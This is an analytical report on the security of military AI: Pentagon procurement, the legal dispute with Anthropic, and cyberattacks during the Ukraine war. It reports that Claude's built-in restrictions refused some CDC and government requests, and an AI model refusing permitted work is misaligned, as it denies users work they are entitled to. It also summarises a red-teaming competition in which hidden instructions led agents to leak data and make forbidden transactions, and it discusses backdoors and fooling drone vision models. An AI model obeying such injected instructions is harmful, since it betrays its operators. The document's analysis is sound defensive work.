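*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a public competition to attack 22 AI agents in 44 realistic situations. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, some typed directly to the agent and others hidden in material it read. More than 60,000 succeeded, for example by getting agents to disclose data or carry out forbidden transactions. The researchers then tried a selection of the best attacks on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and bigger or more capable models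 were not reliably safer.

Only 60,000 of the competition's 1.8 million attacks (3.3%) worked, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, 21 attempts would have a 51% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.967²¹). Real attempts are not independent, however, and the competition used models from early 2025. Newer models may withstand more attempts.

The competitors could see each reply and improve their next attack, whereas an enemy outside a closed network gets no replies. But attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so the enemy could test attacks on a public model and then plant the most successful ones in many messages. The government version may respond differently, which makes these tests less reliable but not useless.

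The damage a hidden instruction can do depends on what the model is allowed to do. If the model can only write a summary, the instruction may mislead an analyst, who can still check the original. But a model that can also redirect a drone or send a file may act on the instruction before anyone looks. Maven's feature for releasing intelligence to partner networks includes a library of disclosure rules that runs on a language model. The Pentagon would be wise not to let that model make the final decision to release a document, much as the Little Bird's builders limited what its camera software could do.

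### What a vendor can change

A vendor has better access to its own model than any outside attacker could get. It chooses the training data, produces the model file and decides when to offer a replacement. In early March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally uses for companies linked to foreign adversaries.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the technical case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data. He argued that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

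The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records Anthropic's reply. The company says that after it supplies a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't access, change or shut down the model, or see what users ask. The model does not change by itself, and to update it Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. The government produced no evidence against this account and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

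This answers the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor that someone at the company planted before delivery. Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had not explained why its own tests would fail to find hidden biases. One possible reason is that testers can't try every phrase that might trigger a backdoor. But that applies to every vendor's models, so it is a reason for stricter controls on all of them rather than for singling one out.

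A vendor can also stop supplying its model. Michael has said that the Pentagon was "single-threaded" on one AI company and could not easily switch to others, because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, while Central Command was using Claude in Iran. According to RUSI, removing them involves much more than disconnecting a program, because people and knowledge have to move too. The Pentagon imposed this deadline itself, but a vendor's bankruptcy or foreign takeover could create the same emergency.

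### The dispute over permitted uses

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began over contract terms, not a security flaw. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its general AI service for staff, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

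Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a vendor of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. Commanders do need to know before a battle what a tool will do.

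The contract's restrictions could not create that uncertainty by technical means. The district court describes them as purely contractual, because Anthropic can't enforce them in software or see whether the Pentagon is complying. If the Pentagon had broken the contract, Claude would have kept running and Anthropic would have had to go to court.

Refusals that a vendor trains into a model can stop a task even if the contract allows it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, found that the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix. Testers can look for such refusals before a model reaches a military unit, and they are much easier to find than a backdoor.

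### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief. The results conflict.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Supply-chain security act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, largely for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, 2–1 for the Pentagon |
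| View of the risk | No reasonable basis to expect sabotage | "Ample support" for the Pentagon's judgement |
| View of the motive | Unlawful retaliation for criticism | A response to a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |

Judge Lin thought the government's conduct undermined its case. Shortly before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic's services under the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating the company as essential. The day after he signed the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Officials later discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities.

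The appeals court deferred more to the Pentagon. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority cited restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The judges wrote that balancing such risks was a job for the president and the defence secretary. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the Pentagon could simply decline to buy a model that did not suit it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

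The courts therefore relied on different but compatible technical facts. The California court stressed that Anthropic can't touch a model after delivery, while the appeals court stressed what the company builds in beforehand. The reasons Stanciuc reports do not include a discovered backdoor, and the California court saw no evidence of one.

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse wrote that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

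### Thirty days to deploy

While the Pentagon was removing one vendor, it was speeding up the adoption of others. Its *AI Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026 requires it to deploy leading models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

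There is a good case for adopting new models quickly. If a company releases a new model every three months and the Pentagon takes six months to evaluate one, soldiers will always be at least two versions behind. Older models may also be easier to fool. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the strategy but agree that many of the barriers were overdue for removal, and they think the military that spreads AI most widely through its forces gains the advantage. With eight vendors, a dispute with one need not leave commanders without a language model.

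But the number of evaluations grows with the number of vendors. If each of the eight released four models a year, the Pentagon would have to assess 32, or one every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal staff to match. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance, the work of showing that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. It repeated the one-month deadline but did not fund assurance or assign it to a particular office.

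Kane and Chaudhry also warn that haste can defeat its purpose. Operators may too readily trust a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates, or stop using a model after it fails in ways nobody had warned them about. The Pentagon has offered little evidence to settle the argument. It missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects and had published nothing on their status by mid-August.

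Military use of commercial AI models has grown fastest in everyday office work. In late August 2026, nine months after GenAI.mil launched, the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to it. The platform, which handles sensitive but unclassified information, had more than 1.7 million users by then. Michael Aaron Cody (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* that the main danger is carelessness, because people tell a friendly chatbot more than they would put in a form.

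Cody acknowledges that the rollout has not led to a catastrophic breach, and he gives no count of smaller ones. The concern is still reasonable, because if one user in 10,000 pasted in something secret each month, there would be 170 leaks a month onto a system not cleared to hold secret information.

Congress set some limits of its own in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 directs the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security that covers threats such as model tampering and prompt injection. Section 1513 calls for extending existing supplier rules to include security standards for companies that supply AI. Section 1533 creates a team to oversee the assessment of AI models.

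The Barrier Removal Board can't waive these duties because they are statutory. But the act lets the Pentagon decide how thorough a test must be, and it sets a June 2027 deadline for the new assessment framework. Under the 30-day rule, a model released in January 2027 would have to be in use by February, months before the framework is due.

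## Attacks on military networks and devices in the war in Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers on both sides have attacked military networks and devices without the limits placed on red teams. They mostly targeted ordinary technology, such as satellite modems, soldiers' tablets and the servers that prepare commercial drones for combat. Companies and governments have examined evidence from some of these attacks, but others are known only from one side's claims.

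### The attack on the KA-SAT network

KA-SAT is a satellite that provides broadband across Europe. The American company Viasat bought it in April 2021, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of Viasat's former partner Eutelsat, still ran the ground network when the invasion began.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes two simultaneous problems that morning. Shortly after 03:00 UTC, modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. Engineers forced the flooding modems offline, but more took their place. From about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network within 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect.

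The attackers had entered through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff reach an internal network from outside. They then moved to the part of the network that engineers use to manage the modems, and simultaneously sent many modems commands that overwrote data needed to connect. The modems executed these commands because they were legitimate and came from a trusted part of the network. Viasat found no sign that the attackers had interfered with the satellite or software updates.

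The day after Viasat published this account, the security company SentinelOne described data-destroying malware called AcidRain and suggested that the attackers had probably delivered it through the supply chain. Viasat confirmed that the malware was used and said the analysis was consistent with its own report. The two accounts are compatible if the attackers used the management commands to run AcidRain.

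CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, cites an EU estimate of at least 27,000 affected devices. Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere. Those outside Ukraine included users in Poland, Germany, Britain, France and the Czech Republic, but neither source gives figures by country. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by the end of March. A factory reset could restore a modem, but sending a new one was often quicker.

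Britain, the United States and the European Union formally blamed Russia in May 2022. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations.

The military effect is less clear. Ukrainian forces and government agencies used some of the disabled modems, and in March 2022 the Ukrainian cybersecurity official Victor Zhora spoke of a "huge loss in communications". Later that year he said that people had misunderstood the remark, and that the army relied mainly on land lines and kept the satellite as a backup. CCDCOE does not say how many military modems failed. The attack may have deprived commanders of a backup at a dangerous moment without cutting off their communications.

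Viasat's government users on the same satellite kept their service because Viasat managed them separately and directly. The Ukrainian military users who lost access relied on a consumer service that one company owned and another operated. Viasat does not say whether this arrangement contributed to the misconfiguration. *Defending KA-SAT*, DEF CON's summary of a talk by Viasat, describes attacks on the network that continued for many weeks.

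### Infamous Chisel and the soldiers' tablets

Ukrainian soldiers carry Android phones and tablets that run military apps alongside ordinary ones. In August 2023, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a joint analysis of malware aimed at these devices. CISA's *Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report* attributes the malware to Sandworm, a hacking group within the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

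The malware replaced a normal system program, ran with full administrator rights and gave its operators remote access through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. It also copied data on a schedule. The last column of this table contains inferences about the data's value to an attacker.

| What the malware collected | How often | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files from Signal, Telegram, WhatsApp and other messaging apps | Daily | Contacts, any readable messages, and material for impersonating the soldier |
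| Files holding logins, keys and VPN settings | Daily | A chance to enter other systems as the soldier |
| Files from Ukrainian military applications | Daily | Whatever those applications had stored on the device |
| Configuration files | Every ten minutes | Early notice of a changed setting |
| A list of machines on the same local network | Every two days | Targets for the next attack |

The last item worried the agencies because it showed "a clear intention to interact with other nearby hosts". An attacker could therefore have used one soldier's tablet to begin an attack on a command post. ITPro's *NCSC, SBU reveal overt Russian cyber campaign* also describes the tablets as a possible way into Ukraine's wider military networks.

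The malware could not replace the system program by itself, so the attackers first needed another way to get administrator rights. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had disclosed the campaign earlier in August. It said that Russian forces captured tablets on the battlefield, studied them and used the access already set up on them to spread malware. This is Ukraine's account, but it is plausible because a captured tablet that is still logged in gives an attacker a route into the network. NGC2's single login carries the same risk.

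How well the campaign worked is less clear. Cybersecurity Help's *Sandworm’s Infamous Chisel malware used in attacks on Ukrainian military tablets* reports that Sandworm "attempted" to infect the military network with nearly ten kinds of malware, while ITPro reports that the hackers did get into tablets. The British defence ministry, as quoted in Ukrinform's *Russia trying to steal information from Ukrainian military through malware*, judged it highly likely that the aim was to steal sensitive military information. Although the forensic evidence of what the malware could do is strong, none of these accounts gives the number of infected tablets or describes what the GRU learned from them.

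The tools were not especially advanced. According to ITPro, investigators found the malware easily once they looked, but Android could not detect it automatically. The five countries published digital fingerprints of the malware's files so that defenders elsewhere could search for them, though a fingerprint stops matching as soon as the attackers change the file.

### Attacks on Delta's users

Delta, Ukraine's main battlefield system, is a better target than a single tablet for an attacker who wants to see the whole battlefield. It combines reports from drones, satellites, cameras and other sensors and shows them to commanders and soldiers.

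In December 2022 hackers took over the email account of a Ukrainian defence ministry employee and used it to write to Delta's users, according to The Record's *Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers*. Security Affairs reports that they also sent messages through chat apps. The hackers asked users to update Delta's security certificates and attached a document that imitated intelligence digests from a police unit in Zaporizhzhia. Anyone who followed the instructions would have installed malware that stole information.

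The attackers did not need a flaw in Delta, because they used a stolen account with a genuine ministry address and soldiers expect to update certificates. Messages sent through messaging apps also bypass the filters on the ministry's mail servers, and a message that seems to come from a comrade gets less scrutiny than an email.

Ukraine's computer emergency response team heard about the campaign on 17 December and warned the public the next day. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* (2025) reports that Ukrainian officials later said they had stopped the campaign while the hackers were still preparing. The messages had already gone out, so the officials presumably meant they acted before the hackers could exploit any stolen data. The article also reports that attacks on Delta were continuing.

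Soldiers' phones were still an entry point for hackers in September 2026. Militarnyi's *Hackers Create Fake Ukrainian Army Brigade Websites and Air-Raid Alert Apps* (2026) describes fake brigade websites and fake alert apps used to get into Apple and Android phones. Soldiers can ignore a strange email more easily than they can do without an app that warns of incoming missiles.

A much bigger claim followed in November, when a pro-Russian hacker called PalachPro told a Russian state news agency of a successful attack on Delta, according to Lenta.ru's *Хакер заявил о взломе военной системы ВСУ* (2026) ("Hacker claims to have broken into Ukrainian military system"). The hacker claimed to have soldiers' personal data and the positions of units at the front. Infox.ru's *Хакер заявил о взломе военной системы ВСУ* (2026) reports that the data supposedly stolen included call signs, crew lists, email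 addresses and phone numbers.

The hacker is the only source for this claim. Even if the data are genuine, they do not prove that the hacker broke into Delta itself, because call signs and phone numbers could come from one officer's infected phone or an older leak. Current positions for many units would be better evidence, since few other systems hold them all.

In *Хакер взломал дата-центры на Украине и получил доступ к данным ВСУ*, Krylova (2026) reported for the Russian government's newspaper on another claim the same hacker had made the month before. PalachPro claimed to have obtained the locations and floor plans of data centres that store the Ukrainian military's documents and software, along with details of their cameras, cooling and fire protection. Russian forces had recently struck several Ukrainian data centres. The article doesn't prove that stolen data guided those strikes, but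 a hacker who can't decrypt a server's contents may still learn its location, which could be used to target it with a missile. Moving or dispersing the servers is then a better defence than a software patch.

AI has also made it easier to look for ways into a network. Militarnyi's *Russian Hackers Used Claude AI to Launch Attacks Against Ukraine and Europe* (2026) reports that the Russian group Midnight Blizzard used Anthropic's Claude to automate espionage against Ukrainian and other European targets. The campaign targeted conventional systems, not AI-enabled ones.

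### The servers behind the drones

Both armies use thousands of small commercial drones made by the Chinese company DJI, which does not want its products used in war. In 2023 a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front released "1001", replacement firmware that removes DJI's restrictions. Shakirov explains in *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network* that the firmware stops the drone from broadcasting its identity, lets it fly higher and farther, and allows it to fly without GPS, which helps against spoofing.

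The group distributed the firmware through special laptops, which it calls terminals, rather than as a public download, to keep it away from civilians and Ukrainians. It gave the terminals to service centres, where they received new versions from the group's own servers. By August 2024 more than 400 centres offered the service.

In July 2025 someone broke into the servers, displayed a false message on the terminals and shut the servers down. The developers told every centre to disconnect its terminals. They said that nobody had altered the firmware installed in the week before the attack and that the risk of a hidden backdoor was extremely low.

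Their admission is fairly good evidence that a break-in occurred, because it embarrassed them and they had little to gain by inventing it. Their assurance about the firmware is weaker evidence, because they had a strong motive to calm their users and a check of one week's installations would miss a change an intruder had made earlier.

Shakirov estimates from the group's figures that the centres had been converting 500 to 560 drones a day, so a week's pause would have delayed 3,500 to 3,900 drones. The real loss was probably smaller, because some analysts doubt the group's figures, other replacement firmware was available, and The Record later described the interruption as brief. The attack might have done far more damage if the intruders had sent out corrupted firmware instead of a false message. The volunteer developers kept their firmware from the enemy by distributing it through one private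 channel, but, as with the F-35, this gave the enemy a single place to attack.

Nobody claimed responsibility. Shakirov thinks it is reasonable to guess that a Ukrainian intelligence agency was behind the attack, partly because of an earlier one. In February 2024, Ukraine's military intelligence agency and the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer hacking group, both took credit for disrupting another Russian firmware project. Kyiv Post reported the agency's claim that the Russian military had lost access to its drones. Shakirov instead says that users could not update their drone controllers. Euromaidan Press' *UK tech is protecting Ukrainian drones from Russian hackers in real-time* cites journalist David Hambling's view that the attack only slowed updates temporarily. The milder accounts are more believable because an update server that stops working does not normally disable drones that already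 have their software.

Claims of cyberattacks on factories should also be treated with caution. In July 2025, hackers said they had crippled the Russian drone maker Gaskar and that thousands of drones would reach the front late. The company admitted only to "an attempted attack" and said it was working normally. The Record could not verify either account.

### Malware for whoever captures a drone

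Soldiers often recover enemy drones that jamming has brought down, then reprogram them and send them back. They usually connect the drone to a computer by cable, which gives the drone's original owner an entry point into the captor's equipment.

According to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes*, Russian soldiers found Ukrainian drones with malware that could burn out a USB port, block reprogramming or reveal the location of anyone who flew the drone again. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* reports similar complaints. Revealing the operator's location would be the most valuable of these effects, because both armies hunt drone pilots.

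The public evidence consists mainly of a video on social media and a Reddit post about it, which Forbes relayed. This suggests that some drones carried hostile code, but does not show how many did or whether any Russian pilot died as a result. Both sides may have an interest in the story whether or not it is true. If Russian soldiers believe it, they will spend time checking each captured drone or throw it away, which helps Ukraine even if few drones are infected. A unit can protect itself fairly cheaply by examining captured equipment on a separate computer that is never connected to a military network.

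### Why jamming led to onboard AI

A jammer can cut a drone off from its pilot or from satellite navigation. A drone can counter jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries commands without radio, or by handling some of the pilot's work on an onboard computer. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, distinguishes drones in which AI takes over for the "last mile", after a pilot has chosen the target, from a newer kind in which AI makes the final choice. The entry points in this table are inferences from how each kind of drone works.

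| Guidance | Radio link to a pilot | What an enemy can still attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, by radio | Throughout the flight | Radio link, pilot, control equipment |
| Pilot, by fibre-optic cable | None | Cable, pilot, control equipment |
| Pilot, then AI for the last mile | Until the pilot has chosen a target | Radio link early in the flight, pilot, scene, model |
| AI chooses the final target | None | Scene, model, stored images, computers that prepared them |

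In July 2025, Russian developers were adding machine learning to the Chernika-2 drone, the Lancet attack drone and the Z-16 reconnaissance drone, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update* (2025). They were also adding optical navigation to the Chernika-2. Optical navigation compares the ground below with stored pictures, so jamming satellite signals does not affect it. The Russians had not yet used the modernised Lancet on a large scale.

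Ukraine has also experimented with autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of a test two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to attack whatever they found, and killed two Russian soldiers. The manufacturer is the only source for this account. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently left office as Ukraine's defence minister, also told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system.

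A drone of the last kind has no command link to jam, so the defender has to shoot it down or deceive its camera.

### What the wreckage revealed

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone struck a building near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three people. Ukrainian officers and the experts who examined the wreckage told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and pick out a target there by itself, most likely propane tanks. A researcher at CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians.

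Investigators first suspected AI because Russian drones in the city had no antennas and carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Some drones failed to explode, which left their computers intact. Ukrainian officials said the data were unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images the drones used to navigate and code listing the kinds of object the drones were trained to attack.

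Nvidia confirmed from The New York Times' photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but the contents of their memory, and the conclusion that no human chose the final target, come from Ukrainian officials and experts. The computer alone would prove little, since it can also run ordinary software. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) says only that a Jetson Orin in a cruise missile "may indicate" AI. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) dates the one in the missile to March 2025, well after Western governments had restricted such exports. By late November, Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) had described the module in several types of Russian strike weapon.

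The way Russia gets these computers adds to the attack surface. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia and says it cannot track each one after it reaches a reseller. A buyer who relies on unofficial middlemen can't easily check whether someone tampered with a computer on the way, though none of these reports mentions such tampering.

An army that sends AI into battle on cheap drones has to expect the enemy to recover some. If each drone had an independent 1% chance of being captured intact, the enemy would have a 99.3% chance of getting at least one out of 500 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Encrypting the AI model would slow the enemy down, but the drone has to decrypt the model to use it, so someone who has the drone may still be able to extract the model.

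Even a list of targets helps the defender. People who know that a drone looks for propane tanks can cover the tanks or put decoys somewhere harmless. The terrain images show which landmarks guided the drone and perhaps the route it took. A working copy of the model would be more useful for designing deceptive patterns. The officials said they had read the images and the code, but did not say they had a working copy. Any advantage would shrink when Russia retrained the model.

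Training data are another target, and the risks differ between simulated and real footage. The Ukrainian drone expert Vadym Kushnikov told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had learned to track objects in virtual reality. An enemy would have to get into the developer's computers to influence simulated scenes, but a model trained on them may perform poorly on real streets. Real footage is more realistic, and Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone models on 500,000 hours of it. However, the enemy helped to arrange much of what those cameras recorded. Watching all the footage once would take 250 people a year at 2,000 working hours each, so software will have to do most of the screening for decoys and other misleading scenes.

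The accounts of these weapons up to November 2026 do not document a successful attack on an AI model in use. Ukrainian investigators recovered and read the software of Russian drones, but nobody has publicly shown that the investigators used what they learned to fool a later drone. The attacks on KA-SAT, the tablets, Delta's users and the firmware servers all exploited conventional software or the people who used it.

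An attack on a model might be hard to recognise from the outside. According to The Insider, the drone in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall because it failed to steer around a building. Its wreckage might have looked much the same if a painted pattern had misled it. A side that found a reliable way to deceive such drones would have good reason to keep the method secret, because an enemy that learned of it could retrain the model.
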